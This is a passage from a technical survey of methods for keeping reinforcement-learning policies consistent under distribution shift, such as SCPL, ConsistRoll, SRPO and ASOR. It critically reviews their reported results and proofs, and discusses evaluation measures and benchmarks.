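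*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1, the practical version, can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems and can generalise worse than ordinary training. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would help, which is a much weaker condition than the original one. Random variation in finite samples makes these failures more likely.

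Several papers try to repair the method or limit the scope of the objections. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) notes that fewer domains can be enough when the shortcuts vary in a structured way, for example along only a few directions. But if a shortcut has the same relation to the label in every training domain, no amount of training data can reveal that it is a shortcut. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) attributes some of IRMv1's failures to training domains that are too similar, and extrapolates the penalty beyond the differences in the data.

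*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) changes the condition. IRM keeps the expected label for given features the same across domains, whereas the new method, MRI, keeps the expected features for a given label the same. The table shows test losses on two versions of the coloured digits, with the same optimisation method for IRMv1 and MRI:

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
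| Ordinary training | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 0.24 |

A model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. In the first version, IRMv1 did better than this in training, with a loss of 0.62, but not in the test domain. MRI came closer to the oracle in both versions, though these are classification tasks with a single known shortcut.

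### Recent tests in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues' block MDP analysis is closely related to bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) examines methods that train networks to measure how close observations are to being equivalent. An exact bisimulation measure removes irrelevant noise completely but is hard to compute. A common approximation compares states only under the current policy, and it is not guaranteed to remove the noise, even when the policy is optimal. The loss for this measure can also interact badly with the other training losses.

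*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more favourable results. Across five experimental settings, with three to five runs each, causal methods were substantially more robust than strong baselines and generalised better. One test used standard control tasks with added features that encoded the best action during training and turned into noise at test time. However, the researchers designed the test environments to isolate specific causal problems, so the gains may be smaller in tasks where nobody knows which shortcuts are present.

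## Matching actions, features or visited states across domains

Invariant risk minimization and related methods are designed to learn from the data which differences between domains are irrelevant, but developers often know this already. For example, they know that repainting a wall does not change how a robot should walk and that rotating a geometry diagram does not change its angles. They can then create two versions of the same situation that differ only in such a detail, and train the policy to treat them alike. This approach compares one policy's responses to the two versions, whereas Distral and LEEP penalise disagreement between separate policies.

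The training objective can match the features the network computes for the two versions, or the probabilities it gives to each action. Neither is suitable if different dynamics require different actions, so some researchers match the states the policy visits instead.

### Matching features

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early form of feature matching. The agent acts and earns rewards only in one reference environment. For each image $s$ that it encounters, the method creates an altered copy $\phi(s)$, for example with a different background colour, and minimises

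$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\|f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s))\|^2\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Under ordinary domain randomization, the agent has to learn the task from all the colours at once. Here it learns the task in one colour, and the penalty carries the behaviour over to the others.

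The first test was Cartpole with a white reference background. An agent trained on randomized backgrounds learned slowly when the colours came from an eighth of the full range, and performed worse when they came from half of it. The agent with the feature penalty learned about as fast as an agent trained only on white, with altered copies from either range. It also scored consistently well on other colours, while the randomized agent's returns varied by colour.

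The second test was a car-racing game with backgrounds from the whole colour range. Agents trained with ordinary randomization failed to learn the task, as did agents trained only on the backgrounds where they scored below average. Agents trained with the feature penalty learned it, and a larger $\lambda$ gave better results on new backgrounds. Both games are simple, and only their colours were varied.

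The size of this penalty depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. Dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every action unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. The penalty also includes feature differences that have no effect on the next layer's output. A divergence between action probabilities has neither problem, but it doesn't detect feature differences that do not yet affect the actions.

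### SCPL: matching actions

Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning, or SCPL, is the method that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy together with a value network, which predicts the return after each action. For every stored image $o$, SCPL makes an altered copy $o'$, either by changing the colours or by blending the image in equal parts with an unrelated photograph. An encoder turns both images into features, and three modules use them:

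1. The value network learns to predict the same return from $o$ and $o'$. It must also give nearly the same prediction when only the most influential pixels remain. To find these pixels, SCPL calculates how strongly each one affects the prediction, then blanks out all but the top 5 or 10 per cent.
2. A dynamics model predicts the reward and the features of the next image, again from both versions.
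3. The policy minimises the usual SAC loss plus a penalty for acting differently on the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_\pi^{\mathrm{SAC}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o')\big)\big], \qquad \beta = 1$$

The policy update does not change the encoder, so the KL term can train the policy to respond consistently to the features it receives, but it cannot train the encoder to filter out the background. That filtering depends on the other two modules.

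The main test was DMC-GB, a set of simulated control tasks with altered colours or moving video backgrounds. The table shows the average return over five tasks and three training runs, where the maximum is about 1,000:

| Test setting | SAC | Best earlier method | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed colours | 411 | 926 | 930 |
| Simple video background | 300 | 909 | 930 |
| Complex video background | 145 | 747 | 853 |

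Most earlier methods already did well in the two easier settings, so SCPL's clear gain was with complex video, where it had the highest return in all five tasks. Sun and colleagues count 13 wins in the 15 combinations of task and setting, but their table supports only ten, including one tie. They trained with colour changes for the colour test and with blended photographs for the video tests, so the developer had to know roughly what kind of change to expect.

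### How much does the KL penalty contribute?

Sun and colleagues tested the modules separately with complex video backgrounds:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| SAC | 145 |
| SAC with the KL penalty | 275 |
| SAC with the dynamics model | 403 |
| SAC with the value terms | 733 |
| SAC with the value terms and the KL penalty | 819 |
| Full SCPL | 853 |

The value terms matter most. On its own, the KL penalty raised the average by 130 points, but almost two thirds of that gain came from one task, in which a simulated figure has to stand up. In the other walking task, it raised the return only from 104 to 132. With the value terms in place, the penalty raised the average by a further 86 points and the return in that walking task by 139. This fits the design, since the policy can respond consistently only if the encoder supplies usable features.

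Sun and colleagues argue that matching features directly is riskier than matching actions, because if the encoder already attends to irrelevant parts of the original image, aligning the features can reproduce that mistake in the altered one. They compare SCPL with SODA, a method that matches features and scored 430 with complex video. The comparison does not show that matching actions works better, because SCPL has several components besides its KL penalty, which scored only 275 on its own. Slaoui and colleagues, by contrast, reported that a penalty on an intermediate layer worked better than one on the network's outputs. A fair test would replace SCPL's KL term with a feature distance and leave everything else unchanged.

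### Robots and driving

In three simulated robot-arm tasks with new backgrounds and complex table textures, SCPL averaged a return of 65.1. The best earlier method, SVEA, which trains the value network on original and altered images, averaged 46.7. Sun and colleagues describe this as a 39 per cent improvement, but percentages mean little here because some returns are negative. Nearly all of the difference came from the task of putting a peg in a box. When the robot had to push a box to a target, SCPL's return fell from 19.2 in training to −3.1, slightly below SVEA's −1.7.

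Sun and colleagues ran the driving test in the CARLA simulator. They trained the policy to drive along a highway at noon in clear weather, then measured how far it drove without a collision in other conditions. SGQN is an earlier method that also uses masks of influential pixels.

| Conditions | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 614 | 643 |
| Wet noon | 473 | 564 |
| Heavy rain, noon | 406 | 442 |
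| Wet sunset | 39 | 271 |
| Light rain, sunset | 59 | 243 |
| Moderate rain, sunset | 63 | 242 |

SCPL drove much farther than SGQN at sunset, but still covered less than half the distance it did in training. It is therefore more robust than the alternatives, but not close to return consistency. The test conditions also include slippery roads, and matching a policy's actions for two pictures of the same road cannot teach it to drive differently when the road is slippery.

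### Where the proof of SCPL's theorem fails

Sun and colleagues justify the KL penalty with a theorem about return. Let $\pi_o$ be the policy's behaviour with the original images and $\pi_p$ its behaviour with the altered ones, both written as rules for the same underlying states. The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If $\alpha$ is the largest such distance in any state, and $\varepsilon$ the largest advantage in absolute value, the theorem states that

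$$R(\pi_o) - R(\pi_p) \le \frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

This bound implies the version with a KL divergence, which an earlier example contradicted. The bound is attractive because $\alpha$ is squared, so halving the difference in behaviour would cut the possible loss to a quarter.

A variant of the earlier example is a counterexample to this version. It has a single choice, a reward of 1 or 0 in the next state, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The policy picks the rewarding action with probability 0.1 when it sees the original image and never picks it when it sees the altered one, so the return falls by $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Here $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the theorem allows a loss of at most 0.02.

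The proof starts correctly. The loss equals the expected sum of discounted advantages, measured relative to $\pi_p$, that the agent collects when it follows $\pi_o$:

$$R(\pi_o) - R(\pi_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_{\pi_p}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In any state, the average advantage under $\pi_p$ itself is zero. Since $\pi_o$ differs from $\pi_p$ by at most $\alpha$, its average advantage is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$. Adding up over all steps gives the standard first-order bound:

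$$R(\pi_o) - R(\pi_p) \le \frac{2\alpha\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example this allows a loss of 0.2, so it holds.

The mistake is in the next step of the proof, which is meant to gain a second factor of $\alpha$. If the two policies have chosen the same actions before step $t$, the proof treats their returns as equal and cancels them. But the policies can still choose different actions at step $t$. In the example there is no earlier step, so the proof cancels the effect of the only decision that matters.

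A quadratic bound does hold for the part of the loss that remains after subtracting a first-order estimate. That estimate is the average advantage of $\pi_o$'s actions in the states that $\pi_p$ visits. In the example, it accounts for the whole 0.05.

Only the first-order bound still holds. It shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ or, as noted earlier, to the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth reduces the bound only to a tenth. Slaoui and colleagues had already proved a linear bound of this kind in 2019.

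The correct part of the proof also gives something useful that the theorem leaves out. The largest difference in any state can be replaced by an average:

$$R(\pi_o) - R(\pi_p) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_o}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_o(\cdot \mid s),\,\pi_p(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The average is taken over the states that the agent visits with the original images, weighted by the discount. Training episodes contain such states, so penalizing the average divergence is reasonable, provided that the test images resemble the altered ones. However, Sun and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the factor multiplying the average $200\varepsilon$. The bound then allows a loss as large as $\varepsilon$ even when the average difference is only 0.005. It therefore gives a reason to reduce the divergence, but little information about how much return the penalty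 protects.

### ConsistRoll: agreement between two views of a question

Similarly, a model that answers questions about images may solve a geometry problem but fail when the diagram is rotated. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ConsistRoll, a modification of GRPO.

For each suitable question, half of the rollout group answers the original image and half answers a rotated copy. ConsistRoll pairs the answers at random, one from each view. If $a_{0,i}$ and $a_{1,i}$ are the answers in pair $i$ and $y^*$ is the right answer, the reward for the answer from view $v$ is

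$$r_{v,i} = \mathbb{1}[a_{v,i} = y^*] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[a_{0,i} = a_{1,i} = y^*], \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

A correct answer gets a reward of 1, plus 0.5 if its partner is also correct. GRPO then standardises the rewards over both views together.

Suppose there are two pairs of answers. Both answers are right in the first pair, and only the rotated view's answer is right in the second. The rewards are 1.5 and 1.5 in the first pair, and 0 and 1 in the second. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, −1.63 and 0. The right answer in the second pair gets no reinforcement because its advantage is 0. Without the bonus, all three right answers would have an advantage of +0.58.

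Pooling the views also produces a gradient for some prompts that would otherwise give none. If both answers to the original image are right and both answers to the rotated one are wrong, separate groups would give no gradient, but a shared group gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the gradient is still zero.

### Why agreement alone rewards consistent errors

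The bonus requires both answers to be right. Zou and colleagues explain that if agreement alone were rewarded, a model could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question without looking at the image.

The problem remains even if agreement is only a bonus on top of the reward for a right answer. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong. One pair is B and B, and the other is C and D. With an ungated bonus of 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so both B answers get an advantage of +1. Ordinary GRPO would give no training signal on this question, but the bonus makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. More common errors match more often, so they receive the bonus more often.

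With the correctness condition, the objective has a simple form. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of a right answer in the two views, and $m$ their mean. Before GRPO's standardisation, the expected reward is

$$\frac{p_0+p_1}{2} + \lambda p_0 p_1 = m + \lambda m^2 - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(p_0,p_1)$$

This objective combines the variance penalty used for return consistency with a term that rewards a higher mean, so it doesn't reward making the two views consistent by lowering the better one. If the views have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the objective is 0.735. It rises to 0.78 if both probabilities become 0.6, but falls to 0.345 if both become 0.3. Improving either view always increases the objective, and improving the weaker view increases it faster.

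The formula also adds noise, particularly since Zou and colleagues used only four answers per question, two for each view. The model writes the two answers in a pair independently, so whether a right answer gets the bonus depends on which answer it happens to be paired with.

### ConsistRoll's results

Zou and colleagues trained on 8,082 mathematics and logic problems with images. A filter removed questions containing words such as "left", "top" or "clockwise", whose answers might change under rotation, and about 7,000 remained for the paired reward. The other questions used ordinary GRPO. These are the average scores, in per cent:

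| Model and tests | Original model | GRPO | ConsistRoll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mathematics and logic | 42.1 | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mathematics and logic | 50.3 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, mathematics and logic | 56.1 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general image questions | 71.8 | 67.8 | 72.3 |

ConsistRoll's largest gain over GRPO is on general image questions, but most of that gain recovers performance that the original model lost in GRPO training. ConsistRoll scores only half a point above the original model on these questions.

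An ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model separates the effect of the bonus from that of the rotated images. GRPO averaged 54.9 per cent over all tests, paired views without a bonus 55.4, and the full method 57.5. Paired views with an ungated agreement bonus averaged 55.2, so rewarding agreement alone added nothing beyond the extra views. The printed scores for the ungated version and the full method are identical on all three measures of HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

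The choice of $\lambda$ may also inflate the reported gain. Zou and colleagues compared six positive weights on the same tests they report, and $\lambda = 0.5$ was the best by more than a point. The other five averaged 56.1, which is still above GRPO, but by only about half as much as $\lambda = 0.5$. The tables don't include variation between training runs.

A separate test measured consistency directly, using 754 geometry problems in their original and rotated forms. It counted how often rotation changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse:

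| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78 | 57 | 82.1% |
| With GRPO | 65 | 55 | 84.1% |
| With ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58 | 46 | 86.4% |
| With GRPO | 48 | 43 | 88.2% |
| With ConsistRoll | 22 | 35 | 91.9% |

With GRPO, rotation changed the smaller model's outcome on 120 problems, but its accuracy differed by only 10 problems, or 1.3 percentage points, between the two views. Comparing only average returns would therefore miss a considerable lack of behavioural consistency.

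This measure is also limited, because it counts a problem as unchanged if the model gives two different wrong answers, and because the test uses the same alteration as training. When Zou and colleagues trained with random noise instead of rotation, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored higher than GRPO in mathematics, at 52.0 per cent, but slightly lower on HallusionBench.

### Matching visited states when the dynamics differ

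A policy should give the same answer for two views of a diagram, but two robots with different masses may need different forces to make the same movement. Suppose an agent moves along a line, and each step changes its position by its action plus a drift. It should visit positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in two domains, one without drift and one with a drift of −0.5. The right action is 1 at each step without drift and 1.5 with it. If the agent copies the actions from the first domain in the second, it gets only as far as position 1.5.

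Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) base their method, SRPO, on this observation in *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*. They illustrate the problem with a policy that earned a return of 3,820 on a simulated one-legged robot. When they reduced the robot's body mass by 30 per cent, the same policy earned 2,274. A common remedy is a context encoder, a network that infers the current dynamics so that the policy can adapt. But this separates the data by dynamics, so experience with a heavy robot does little to help train a policy for a light one.

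SRPO shares information about states instead. The discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ is

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s)$$

Xue and colleagues found that in many environments with similar structures, the best policies for different dynamics have similar state distributions $d^\pi$. Their method, SRPO, estimates this distribution from the pooled data by treating states with high estimated value as states that a good policy would visit. A classifier learns to recognise these states, and the policy gets extra reward for visiting them. SRPO can be added to an algorithm that already uses a context encoder, and that algorithm then chooses the actions needed to reach those states.

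The theory behind SRPO requires "homomorphous" decision processes, in which any state transition possible under one set of dynamics is possible under the others. The reward must also depend mainly on the states. If the reward penalizes large forces, for instance, the best route for a heavy robot may differ from the best route for a light one.

Two policies can visit the same states and still behave differently, as the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out. An agent that walks clockwise around a ring of four cells spends a quarter of its time in each, and so does one that walks anticlockwise. If only clockwise steps earn a reward, the second agent earns nothing. SRPO is less exposed to this problem because it keeps the task's own reward. Comparing actions as well as states is not enough when the dynamics vary, and *OMPO* (2024) argues that the comparison must then also include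 the next state.

A developer who knows which distribution of states is desirable does not need to infer it from data. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) trains policies to reach and hold a specified distribution, such as a range of running speeds for a simulated robot.

### When a good state is out of reach

*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows how SRPO's assumption can fail. In its example, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. Each step subtracts 0.02 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 1, and stepping into lava ends the episode. One block of lava stays in the first row, while another appears in row 2, 3, 4 or 5.

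The best route depends on where the second block is, so a cell on the best route in one layout may be a detour or covered by lava in another. Rewarding the agent for visiting every cell that was valuable in some layout therefore pulls it towards cells that are useless or unreachable in the current one. In the experiment, SRPO improved only slightly on PPO. Both did poorly when the second block was in row 5, because they treated two cells in that row as desirable.

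Traffic causes the same problem. On an empty road, a good driver may spend much of the time at high speed, but in dense traffic those states are unsafe or impossible to reach.

The proposed solution is to match only globally accessible states. A state qualifies if, under every set of dynamics, some policy can reach it. The method, called ASOR, maximises return while limiting the distance between the policy's distribution of states and that of an optimal policy restricted to globally accessible states. In practice it works as follows:

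1. ASOR ranks the states in a batch by their estimated value and by an estimate of how often policies visit them.
2. States that rank high on both measures form a target set, and all other states form a second set.
3. A classifier $\omega(s)$ learns to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the target set.
4. The algorithm replaces the reward $r$ with $r + \lambda \log \omega(s)$ and trains the policy as usual.

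With $\lambda = 0.3$, the policy's penalty is about 0.03 for a state with $\omega = 0.9$ and about 0.69 for one with $\omega = 0.1$. In the lava grid, ASOR clearly outperformed both PPO and SRPO.

How often policies visit a state only roughly indicates whether it is reachable in every domain. A state may be reachable everywhere but rarely visited because exploration was poor, or it may be common because two of three domains lead to it, though the third does not. The restriction also has a drawback when it works as intended. High speed is not a globally accessible state, so the extra term can discourage driving fast on an empty road, where that would be best, unless the task's own reward outweighs it.

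Xue and colleagues prove that the return falls short of the best possible return by at most a sum that includes the term $2R_s/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_s$ limits the difference in reward caused by a detour's extra steps. They put $R_s$ at 0.03 for the lava grid. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the term is 6, but no episode in that grid can earn more than 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in the paper's own example, even if the distributions match perfectly.

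### Results for robots and a racing game

The main experiment used stored data from three simulated robots, each with normal dynamics, three times the body mass, or ten times the density of the surrounding medium. MAPLE, the base algorithm, infers the dynamics from recent experience. The table shows normalised scores, averaged over four datasets per robot and four training runs:

| Robot | MAPLE | With SRPO | With ASOR |
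|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

About two thirds of ASOR's gain over MAPLE came from Hopper. HalfCheetah improved least, which fits the theory because this robot cannot fall over, so the dynamics hardly affect which states it can reach. The Walker2d results are harder to explain, because CQL, a standard algorithm with no mechanism for handling different dynamics, beat ASOR on the two datasets with the most skilled behaviour (0.63 to 0.29 and 0.75 to 0.49).

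Ablations support both rankings. The average was 0.40 without the ranking by value and 0.39 without the ranking by visits, close to SRPO's score. Dividing the states at random gave 0.34. But ASOR also scored 0.34 with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, slightly below MAPLE alone, so a developer has to choose the weight with some care.

These scores are averages, so they do not show whether performance became more even across the three kinds of dynamics. ASOR could have raised every return, or only the ones that were already high.

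Xue and colleagues also tested ASOR in a racing game with trampolines, conveyor belts and swinging hammers that behave differently on each of ten maps. The success rate was 36.1 per cent with PPO, 37.6 with SRPO and 38.7 with ASOR. The methods differed more on other measures. Jumping is necessary on hilly maps but wastes time on flat ones. The rate of unnecessary jumps was 6.4 per cent with PPO, 4.0 with SRPO and 2.9 with ASOR. The agent got stuck 1.2 per cent of the time with PPO, 3.8 with SRPO and 0.5 with ASOR.

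## How consistency is tested under distribution shift

The experimental design and the choice of measure affect which training method appears to keep a policy consistent. A policy that keeps its return when a wall changes colour may fail when the camera moves, and one policy may have a higher average return than another but a lower return in its weakest domain.

### The basic experiment

A clear test changes one component of the domain at a time, such as the friction or the camera position. Researchers fix the training domains, train several policies that differ only in their random seed, and run each policy in domains with that one change. Under the protocol of Wibowo and colleagues, they should also state the size of the change, repeat the experiment without it as a reference, and limit their conclusions to the components they tested.

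A specialist trained in each test domain with the same algorithm serves as the reference for what is achievable there.

Researchers must also decide whether the policy may keep learning after the distribution shifts. The test measures generalisation if they freeze the policy's parameters and adaptation if they let training continue. With continued training, the result depends on how long it lasts before they evaluate the policy.

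### Measures that rank policies differently

For returns $R^d(\pi)$ in $m$ test domains and specialist returns $R^d_*$, the average return, the worst-domain return, the return gap and the largest shortfall are

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_d R^d(\pi), \quad R_{\min} = \min_d R^d(\pi), \quad \Delta = \max_d R^d(\pi) - \min_d R^d(\pi), \quad S = \max_d\big(R^d_* - R^d(\pi)\big)$$

The action KL is the earlier measure of behavioural consistency, averaged over both directions so that it doesn't matter which domain comes first:

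$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o^d(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o^{d'}(s))\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o^{d'}(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o^d(s))\big)\Big]$$

The distribution $\mu$ determines the states in which the comparison takes place.

For a policy that keeps learning, let $Z_t$ be its performance in episode $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the shift follows episode $t_0$ and performance reaches its lowest point at $t_{\min}$, the recovery time is

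$$T = \min\{t \ge t_{\min} : Z_t \ge Z_{\mathrm{rec}}\} - t_0$$

where $Z_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is a target that the researchers choose in advance.

Here are invented results for two policies in three domains, where the specialists earn 10, 9 and 4:

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in the three domains | 9, 9, 3 | 6, 5, 4 | |
| Average return | 7 | 5 | X |
| Worst-domain return | 3 | 4 | Y |
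| Return gap | 6 | 2 | Y |
| Largest shortfall | 1 | 4 | X |
| Action KL | 0.30 | 0.02 | Y |
| Recovery time, in episodes | 40 | 90 | X |

Policy X has a low return in the third domain mainly because that domain is hard. X's return is within 1 point of the specialist's in every domain, while Y's is well below what is achievable in the first two. Y is still the better choice for a developer who needs a return of at least 4 in every domain.

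### What the common benchmarks vary

Most benchmarks change only a few components, and several of the best known concentrate on appearance.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Video games | Level layout and appearance, generated from a new seed |
| DMC-GB | Simulated robot control | Colours, or a video in the background |
| CARLA | Driving | Weather and light, and in some tests the road layout |
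| RL-ViGen | Robot hands, arms and legs, driving | Appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout or robot body |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Simulated control | Disturbances to observations, actions, rewards or the environment |
| Multi-domain reasoning sets | Questions for language models | Subject, and usually the checker |

RL-ViGen, a benchmark from 2023, shows why one kind of visual change cannot stand in for another. Wibowo and colleagues compared its published scores with training performance, which they estimated from the published learning curves. These are success rates, in per cent, for three image-based methods on tasks with a simulated robot hand, using the harder version of each change:

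| Method | Training | New colours | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 22 |

The three methods are almost equal in training. PIE-G is clearly the best with new colours and the worst with a new camera view.

Percentage losses can also mislead. In RL-ViGen's driving task, the DrQ method's return fell from about 38 in training to 23 in the hardest weather, a 40 per cent loss. Another method, SRM, fell from 92 to 45, a 51 per cent loss. DrQ looks more robust by this measure, but SRM's return in the hardest weather was almost twice as high.

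Robust-Gymnasium, from 2025, covers changes that visual benchmarks leave out. With PPO on a simulated running robot, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations reduced the return from 5,751 to 901, while adding it to the actions reduced the return to 3,790. This doesn't establish that observation noise is generally worse, because equal standard deviations in different units are not equally large disturbances. The reward test instead adds noise to the rewards during training and evaluates the policy without noise. The return rose to 6,812, but ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the gain, because the two policies were trained separately.

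For language models, researchers usually combine existing test sets from mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, so subjects with more tests count more in the average. If six of ten tests are in mathematics and one is in law, a gain of 5 points in mathematics raises the average by 3 points, while a loss of 5 points in law lowers it by only 0.5. Averaging within each subject first avoids this. Small tests also give imprecise scores. A year of the AIME competition has 30 problems, so a model that solves 60 per cent of them has a standard error of about 9 points if it tries each problem once.

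### Testing every policy in every environment

A fuller test is to train one policy in each environment and then run every policy in every environment. *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) presents such results as matrices, where each row is a policy, each column is an environment, and each entry is an average return. The paper's method learns from such data to predict, after at most four steps in a new environment, which policy will suit it.

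The tests use three simulated tasks with 20 environments each. A four-legged robot walks in wind from different directions, a swimming robot moves through different currents, and a spaceship flies past two electric charges of varying strength. Each environment has its own PPO policy, trained there for three million steps. The rest of this discussion assumes, based on the numbering, that each policy has the same number as the environment it was trained in.

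In the walking task, a table of average returns would not show the trade-off between policies 5 and 11. Policy 5 has the highest average return over the 20 winds, 418, but its return in wind 11 is −264. Policy 11 averages only 260, but its lowest return is 84, the best minimum of any policy.

The swimming matrix has a different pattern. Policy 8 has a return of 214 in current 1 and 25 in current 11, a return gap of 189. Yet it has the highest return of all 20 policies in 18 of the 20 currents, and is within 6 points of the best in the other two. Almost all of its return gap comes from the currents, since swimming against a current is slower for every policy. Raileanu and colleagues conclude from their matrices that a policy trained in one environment does not generalise well to the others. The walking results support this, but the swimming results mostly do not.

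The highest return in each column of the matrices is a safer reference than the return of the specialist, the policy trained in that environment. Raileanu and colleagues treat the specialist as an upper bound, but in the walking matrix it has the best return in only five of the 20 winds. In wind 1, the specialist earns 598 and policy 5 earns 935. In the spaceship task, three of the 20 policies earn zero everywhere, including the environment where they trained. Their return gap is zero, and any other policy would look excellent compared with them.

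### Performance before and after a shift

A single average also doesn't show how performance changes over time. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) gives the example of three agents that have the same average return of 10 under a steadily worsening shift. One stays level and another declines slowly. The third starts highest but ends lowest, which makes it a poor choice for long-term use.

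If researchers control when the shift occurs, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running a second copy of the agent without it. In a deterministic simulator with the same random seed, the two copies behave identically until the shift, so any later difference is due to the shift. The estimate, known as difference-in-differences, is

$$\big(\bar Z^{\text{shift}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Z^{\text{shift}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(\bar Z^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Z^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

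The control matters most when the policy is still improving, as experiments by Wibowo and colleagues illustrate. They trained agents with PPO, DQN and A2C (an older policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a value network) to reach a target in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes they made one of the five changes listed earlier, such as moving the obstacles or displacing the agent's view, then continued training for another 150 episodes. They ran each combination of algorithm and change five times and measured the success rate, which remains comparable when the reward scale changes.

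After DQN's action scores were rounded, its average success rate fell by 0.091, from 0.958 in the 50 episodes before the change to 0.867 in the 150 after it. Over all 400 episodes, DQN averaged 0.687 without any change and 0.639 with rounding. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the 0.048 difference comes entirely from the last 150, where it averages about 0.128. The before-and-after comparison therefore underestimates the loss by more than a quarter. For PPO with a displaced view, such a comparison has the wrong sign, because its success rate rose from 0.733 to 0.756 but was still below that of PPO without the change.

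For settings outside a laboratory, where nobody controls when a shift occurs, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest fitting a trend to the agent's performance and extending it over the next 100 episodes. The forecast includes intervals that should contain 99 per cent of future results. They count one algorithm as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap. The forecast can reveal a gradual decline, but it assumes that the trend continues, so it cannot predict a new kind of shift.

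### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine several aspects of adaptation into one number, the shift adaptation score or SAS. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be average performance before and after the shift, $Z_{\min}$ the lowest performance after it, $Z_{\text{end}}$ the final performance, and $H$ the number of episodes after the shift. The score is

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}), \qquad \mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}\,\big(1 - (Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min})\big)\,(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

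The numerator is high if the policy performs well after the shift and at the end, while slow recovery increases the denominator and so lowers the score. The recovery time $T$ is zero if performance never falls below its earlier average or never drops below the target, and equals $H$ if the policy needs to recover but fails to reach the target.

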